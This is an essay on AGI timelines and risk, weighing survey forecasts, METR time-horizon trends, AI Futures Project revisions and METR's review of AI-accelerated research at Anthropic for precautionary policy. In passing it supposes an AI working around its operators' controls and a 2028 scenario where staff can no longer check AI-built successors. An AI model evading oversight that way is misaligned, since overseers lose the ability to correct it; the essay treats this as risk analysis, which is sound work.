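# Whether AGI May Be Further Away or Less Dangerous Than Believed, and What That Uncertainty Means for Precautionary Policy

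## Two different reasons for being less worried

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, both inside and outside those companies, fear that it could kill a large part of humanity or take control of the future from humans. Other well-informed people worry much less, for two kinds of reasons. They may think AGI will take longer to build than the more worried researchers expect, or that AGI, once built, is less likely to cause a catastrophe than those researchers assume.

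Either reason, if sound, lowers the chance of disaster over the next ten or fifteen years. Their implications differ after that, so a government has to know which one it is relying on when it decides what to spend on prevention or which rules to write.

### What the words mean

OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this wording leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on that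 scale, with serious gaps in basic abilities such as long-term memory. A system with a poor memory might still do a great deal of paid work, so AGI could arrive in different years under the two definitions.

AGI has already arrived by a low enough standard, so the claim that it is far away is incomplete without a definition. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the best current systems count as AGI. Ord would set a higher standard but grants that the point is debatable.

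The term "transformative AI" describes a system's effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky introduced it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system need not be general. An AI that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough. Some writers use the term more strictly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reserve it for AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, which puts it somewhat above AGI. Under Karnofsky's definition, which applies here, transformative AI could arrive before AGI.

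Authors differ a good deal on how large an AI-caused disaster must be to count as an AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and skilled forecasters, defines it as AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population, currently more than 800 million people, within five years. The survey has a separate category for smaller events, which starts at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Growiec and Prettner count human extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Humanity could lose control without mass death, or suffer mass death and recover, so a probability estimate for one of these outcomes can't be used for another.

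A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year (Ord's example) faces a risk with a stated probability. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probability or on the model that should produce it. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the term also covers disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. All three kinds of disagreement apply to AI.

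Precautionary policy is action against a possible serious harm before anyone has established how likely the harm is. The classic official wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how much precaution is enough, and the word "cost-effective" still lets a government reject a measure that costs too much for what it achieves.

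### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who seem to disagree about when AGI will come are often talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when that capability becomes part of widely used products and ways of working. The third is transformation, which begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

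In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof shows what such a system can do, but not how many firms have reorganised their work around AI, let alone what has happened to wages.

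The gap between the stages can be voluntary, legal or economic. Anthropic at first chose to withhold its Mythos model. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models that were already on the market, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. US factories began to electrify two to four decades before the gains showed up in productivity across the sector. Sarma and colleagues give that history but warn against relying on it, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

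Mass unemployment requires mass deployment, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease might require only one system in one building. It might not even require AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. They would therefore tie safety and security measures to capabilities, and let labour and education policy follow the economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust. So a person who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy has a reason to expect transformation to come late, but whether they also have a reason to expect danger to come late depends on how the harm would happen. In the calculation that follows, "arrival" means that the capability exists.

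### Arrival times danger

The two reasons for lower concern correspond to two factors in one sum. To get the probability of an AGI-caused catastrophe by 2040, take each year up to 2040, multiply the probability that AGI arrives in that year by the probability of catastrophe given that it does, and add up the results:

P(catastrophe by 2040) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe by 2040, given arrival in year t)

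The terms can be added because AGI can arrive for the first time in only one year. The second factor in each term, the conditional danger, may differ from year to year. The sum holds whether or not arrival and danger are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar product as an accounting identity, not an estimate of risk, because all its content comes from the numbers put into it. The sum covers only catastrophes that follow AGI, so an estimate of the whole risk from AI needs another term for what less capable systems might do.

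Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive, whichever year it comes. Ignoring any lag between arrival and catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. That estimate falls to 2.5% if a sceptic about arrival persuades everyone that the chance of AGI by 2040 is 25%, or if a sceptic about danger instead persuades them that the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 5%.

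The agreement ends in 2040. If AGI is certain to arrive before 2100, the same assumptions give quite different totals for the century. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Case | Arrival by 2040 | Danger if AGI arrives by 2040 | Danger if it arrives later | Catastrophe by 2040 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
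| Late arrival, extra time wasted | 25% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Late arrival, extra time used well | 25% | 10% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Low danger | 50% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Late arrival by itself postpones the risk. People live safely in the intervening years, but the total risk for the century stays at 10%. The total falls only if conditional danger is lower for later arrivals because people have used the time to learn how to build or control these systems. Even then, part of the improvement comes from the learning rather than the delay. If the danger after 2040 were 4%, the early timetable would also have a lower total, 7% instead of 10%. Delay could also increase the total if conditional danger rose over time. If it rose to 15% after 2040, for example because more countries had joined a race to build AGI, the risk for the century would be 13.75% on the late timetable and 12.5%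 on the early one.

Nobody has measured how much protection an extra year provides, and it could be ample or almost none. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this unknown. In one numerical scenario, based on a forecasting group's judgments and not on data, safety research must cut the monthly hazard from the final, most capable model about 57-fold, or nearly six halvings, to bring it under a fixed ceiling. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development.

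Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which accumulates each month, from the danger of each step up to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the capability increase and not its speed. Slow progress through dangerous capability levels therefore adds months of exposure without changing the danger of each step. Delay is more reassuring when the dangerous models do not exist yet, but safety researchers then have no such models to study, and early research may be less useful than research done closer to their arrival.

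### Why the difference matters for policy

Two people can roughly agree on the overall probability of doom and still favor different policies. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with hypothetical profiles that break that probability into steps. In one, transformative AI is certain to arrive, and the later steps combine to give about a 20% chance of doom. In another, it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 37.5% chance of leading to doom if it does, for a total of about 19%. A permanent stall in AI progress would remove the entire risk in either case, but a stall is impossible under the first profile, so a planner who accepts that profile can reduce the risk only by making the technology safer. A planner who accepts the second can also consider whether to build it.

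People who expect AGI to arrive late have more reason to do work that takes years to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students and doing foundational research, most of which would be poor uses of time with only three years left. By contrast, Google DeepMind could not rule out AGI before 2030, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on safety measures that developers can build into current systems and leaves more foundational work out of scope. Ord also expects both the leading firms and the core technology to look different by 2035, so a long wait is a reason not to tailor rules to today's companies and chips.

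The belief that AGI poses little danger gives no reason for this long-range preparation. If AGI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whenever it comes, a research programme to prevent one is about as unnecessary in 2050 as in 2030, and the money would do more good on ordinary problems such as fraud or lost jobs. Different evidence also bears on the two beliefs. A system that completes months of engineering work unaided is evidence against late arrival but has little direct bearing on whether AGI is dangerous. A system that worked around its operators' controls would count more strongly against low danger, even if it were no more capable than the model before it.

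A person can hold either belief without the other. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off to work on productively. This argument depends only on late arrival. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil one day, so his argument wouldn't reassure anyone who comes to expect AGI by 2030. An engineer who expects AGI in three years but regards it as a tool that will stay under its owners' control holds only the other belief.

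*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either of two questions: the probability of AGI by 2043, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. Open Philanthropy told entrants to address only one. Because the dates differ, multiplying an answer to one question by an answer to the other does not give the probability of catastrophe, though it is an easy mistake to make with published figures.

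Soon or late, dangerous or benign: the two questions together allow four kinds of future. "Benign" here means only that catastrophe is unlikely, and a benign AGI could still put many people out of work. One imagined example of each:

- Soon and dangerous. In 2028 a company lets its AI take over the research that produces the next AI, and within months its staff can no longer check what they are building. Ord, writing for Forethought, would bet on something like this if transformative AI came within two years.
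- Soon and benign. By 2029 AI does most office work and does what its owners tell it. Economic growth picks up, and governments spend the next decade on retraining, taxes and pensions.
- Late and benign. AGI arrives in the 2050s after a long run of modest improvements. Engineers have found and fixed the faults of each generation before the next one appears, and offices change about as gradually as factories did with electric motors.
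- Late and dangerous. AGI arrives in the same decade, but the early warnings named dates that passed without incident. Governments stopped listening and closed their safety institutes, and the builders of the first AGI know little more about controlling it than their predecessors did in 2026.

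## What forecasts of AGI's arrival say and how earlier ones scored

Published forecasts for AGI, or for something close to it, range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. Forecasters mainly survey experts once, put the same questions to a standing panel at intervals, or extrapolate a measure that has improved steadily. Extrapolation also requires judgment, though it looks more objective than polling. The forecaster has to decide whether the trend will last and which point on it counts as AGI.

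### Surveys and panels

To survey experts, researchers ask a group, such as everyone with a recent paper at a leading conference, when a specified milestone will happen, and report the median answer. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered such a survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But knowing the technology is a different skill from forecasting, and people who answer a one-off survey get no chance to learn from their errors.

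The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a group that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

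The definition of AGI in that wave was demanding. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panel was asked when, if ever, more than half its members would agree that such a system existed.

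The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year at around 2057. (The products are approximate, since each number is a median over many people.)

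The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to the level that includes agriculture and 11% to the top level, which includes the rise of humans. They therefore gave about a 35% chance to AI having an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, but only about 20% to AGI arriving by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second a median, so they aren't exactly comparable, but it is consistent to give the first outcome a higher probability because transformative AI could arrive before AGI.

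### The time horizon and its doubling time

The trend that has most influenced recent forecasts comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the task's length in human time, h:

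log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(h)

The fitted number α is larger for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The same curve also gives an 80% horizon for uses that need more reliability, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

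The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI with that horizon can do only some two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with full instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. The human times are those of a capable newcomer rather than someone who knows the project.

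Extrapolation from here takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time needed to reach a target is

t = D × log2(target / present)

If the present horizon is 16 hours, the longest that METR thought its tasks could measure reliably in May 2026, then a work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or just under seven doublings away. Counting from May 2026, those doublings would take about 25 months (until mid-2028) at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 49 months (until mid-2030) at a doubling time of seven months.

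METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early-2026 revision of the measure, put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The essay also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

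The slowdown had not appeared by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a summary of press coverage, Faisal (2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks still doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a work-year would take another 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace and 40 at the slow one.

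By the same formula, the median expert forecast in the LEAP survey implies that progress would slow sharply. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. That increase takes 2.4 doublings, which at METR's older, slower pace would take 17 months and end in the autumn of 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 instead would require a doubling time of 18 to 24 months. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, while others may not have done the calculation. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028, much closer to METR's older trend.

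### Objections to the measure

The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In METR's equation, a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed this relationship to curve, and their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did on all 12 scores they used.

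Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly changes the history of older models, whose horizons fell inside the flat stretch.

Long tasks are a bigger problem for forecasters than short ones. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way beyond that. Six of the seven doublings between 16 hours and a work-year lie past the 30-hour mark. If difficulty barely rises over part of that range, the length of the tasks AI can do could jump by months at once, while a steep rise could delay progress for years.

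In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated a plain ability score for each system and rescaled it, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its hours can't be taken literally. How long a task takes humans also strongly predicts its difficulty across METR's software tasks as a whole, though other researchers found that it predicts difficulty only weakly for understanding video and for a broad range of economically relevant work.

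*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker where the work called for judgment. Data from OpenAI and Google suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores with what the two companies reported about their own staff's use of the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

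A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also double every 3.6 months, they trail the benchmarks by only a year and a half. Naam's second finding would be a more serious problem for the extrapolations. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than they predicted between June and October 2026. Four months is a short record, but if the gap keeps widening, no fixed allowance for messy work would correct a forecast made from benchmarks.

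### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The earliest prominent dates for AGI's arrival come from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and improves itself into superintelligence, far beyond any human, during 2027. The group has since changed its forecasts several times, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones.

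For most of that period its main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032, both well after the scenario's date. This gap overstates how much their forecasts changed because, as Todd notes, *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely single year, which was earlier than their median.

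Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast time-horizon trend, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the formula above, that change shortened his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

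This sensitivity led the group to look for other trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the excess would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

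The forecast's weak point is its starting value of 2 for the uplift programmers get from AI. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the forecast date for the automated coder back by about a year.

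The three forecasters weighed all their methods and gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

Three months later the group made its sharpest revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November, gives 2027 as the year in which every author expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive. AI meets this standard if a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, which is a harder test than automated coding. In August even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Press reports that still cite the group's longer timelines from the start of the year are out of date, since the group has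 replaced those dates three times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. A speed-up caused by AI is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

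Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power for training as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

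The uncertainty around the doubling is large, and METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. The calculation alone gives between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, according to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The result may hold only for tasks that a computer can grade. An underestimate of Anthropic's earlier progress would also make the latest year look faster than it was.

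Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping rival developers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing. AI's share of the acceleration and the bottlenecks matter most for a forecast because they determine whether the acceleration will feed on itself. METR takes no payment from AI companies and was free to disclose that redactions had occurred, so its judgment deserves weight. But readers must largely take that judgment on trust, and METR's own staff disagreed about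 parts of it.

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, which raises Cotra's figure to about 10. Anthropic's employees informally put their own figure at about 12. Cotra calls her number very uncertain, and self-reports of this kind have a poor reputation, but the two estimates are close.

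Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of their own models, published less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large or larger by November 2026. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

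Most of these methods draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The whole revision also assumes a value near the middle of METR's range. If the true value were at the bottom, a factor of 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.2. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Such a result would have surprised hardly anyone, and the August forecasts could have been left unchanged.

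The nonprofit METR wrote in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that it was plausible Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed, however, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
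|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AGI by a higher standard than today's best systems meet | Median 2038, with a wide spread |
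| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

A headline that contrasts 2027 with 2050 compares forecasts of different events. An AI that does AI research better than any human might still be unable to run a law firm, and LEAP's version of AGI has to be on sale at an acceptable price. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The LEAP question included no such condition, so a panellist who expects strict regulation would give a later date without thinking the technology is any harder to build.

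Still, definitions cannot explain most of the gap. The system in the table's last row is at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, since it must beat the top experts and not just the 90th percentile. AI Futures gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave their AGI about 20% by 2039. Price and commercial release might account for a few years of the difference, but hardly for decades.

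The time-horizon questions separate the two causes more clearly because everyone was forecasting the same number. The median LEAP expert still expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success about three years later than the trend implied. So there is a real disagreement about the speed of progress, even when forecasters don't have to define AGI.

Some of the remaining difference between the forecasts comes from when they were made. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, six months before METR reported on Anthropic, and its next forecasts may give earlier dates. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the two camps. He gives a wide range of dates because he takes seriously both very fast progress and several reasons for delay.

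### How earlier forecasts scored

In the summer and autumn of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts predicted dangers to humanity, along with nearer events that could be used to check their accuracy. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. An AI did so in July 2025. Events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone proves little about the superforecasters' accuracy.

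That forecast was one of many, however. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

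Todd's own predictions from August 2025 were bolder than most but still underestimated AI's progress. He expected the best AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years earlier than the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

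He gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also failed to see that steady progress can produce accelerating scores at the low end of a test, where going from 2% to 4% may take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts that accounted for the new trend were sometimes still too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, above what the long-run trend implied, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a model released in the meantime already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but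 the work-week horizon reported in November is at the top of her range. The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress overall than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as they had forecast. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some months later than in the scenario, and AI sped up programming less than they had assumed. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year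 instead of $18 billion.

As 2026 went on, events began to catch up with the scenario. The authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. They were grading their own work, though they published every prediction and its outcome. Todd, an outsider, also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, more than the $38 billion the scenario had forecast for its leading company.

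Most forecasters, including Todd, predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was 5.7% at the end of 2025, somewhat above the 4% that most forecasters had expected. The large errors were in forecasts of how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics.

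### Whether past misses justify earlier dates

Unbiased forecasters should overestimate the pace of AI progress about as often as they underestimate it. Superforecasters and experts have underestimated it four years running, which suggests a bias that may still affect their current forecasts of when AGI will arrive. This argument has some force, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily.

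The misses are not independent. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem all involve mathematics, and the faster trend since 2024 explains most of the errors made in 2025. Ten wrong forecasts with a common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Researchers also choose benchmarks that a computer can score, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

Many forecasters have also already revised their forecasts. Todd thinks he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later predictions were more accurate. For LEAP members who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the expected effect of AI by 2040 rose by 0.2 levels on Silver's scale among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters. Adjusting a revised forecast again because of the old misses counts the same evidence twice.

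The LEAP panel's spring forecasts for the time horizon were already too slow when the survey closed. The experts expected the 80% horizon to take eight months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4, but METR reported most of that gain within three weeks. That supports a date for AGI earlier than 2050, but it doesn't show how much earlier. The 24 years to 2050 shouldn't be shortened in the same ratio, because a few months' error on a software test is weak evidence of how long AI will take to master the parts of a profession that no test covers.

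The AI Futures Project's record justifies at least a small correction in the opposite direction, towards later dates. If events run at 70–90% of the pace the project describes, something it expects in 12 months will take between 13 and 17, and a superhuman AI researcher forecast for late 2027 would arrive in 2028. Correcting both groups' forecasts for their past errors would therefore bring their dates closer together, though most of the gap would remain. Cautious forecasts of effects on GDP and employment have held up, so past errors give no reason to move those dates.

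## Why AGI could still be further away

Anyone who expects AGI in the 2040s after a year like 2026 needs a reason to think that progress will slow or that recent progress matters less than it seems. Sceptics argue that AI may stay weak at work that nobody can grade quickly, and that AI research may contain steps that AI can't speed up. Chips and money may also run short. People may be slow to adopt what AI laboratories build, though this would delay the effects of AGI more than AGI itself.

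### Work that a computer cannot grade

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which needs many practice tasks and a fast, reliable way to grade each attempt. Programming and mathematics provide both, because a computer can run the code or check the proof. But it may take years to judge a choice of research direction, and even then experts may disagree. If skills learned on gradable tasks don't transfer to tasks that are hard to grade, AI could far outperform people at half the work of a profession but remain mediocre at the other half, and so fall short of AGI.

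METR's November 2026 update included two experiments. In one, models designed new evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

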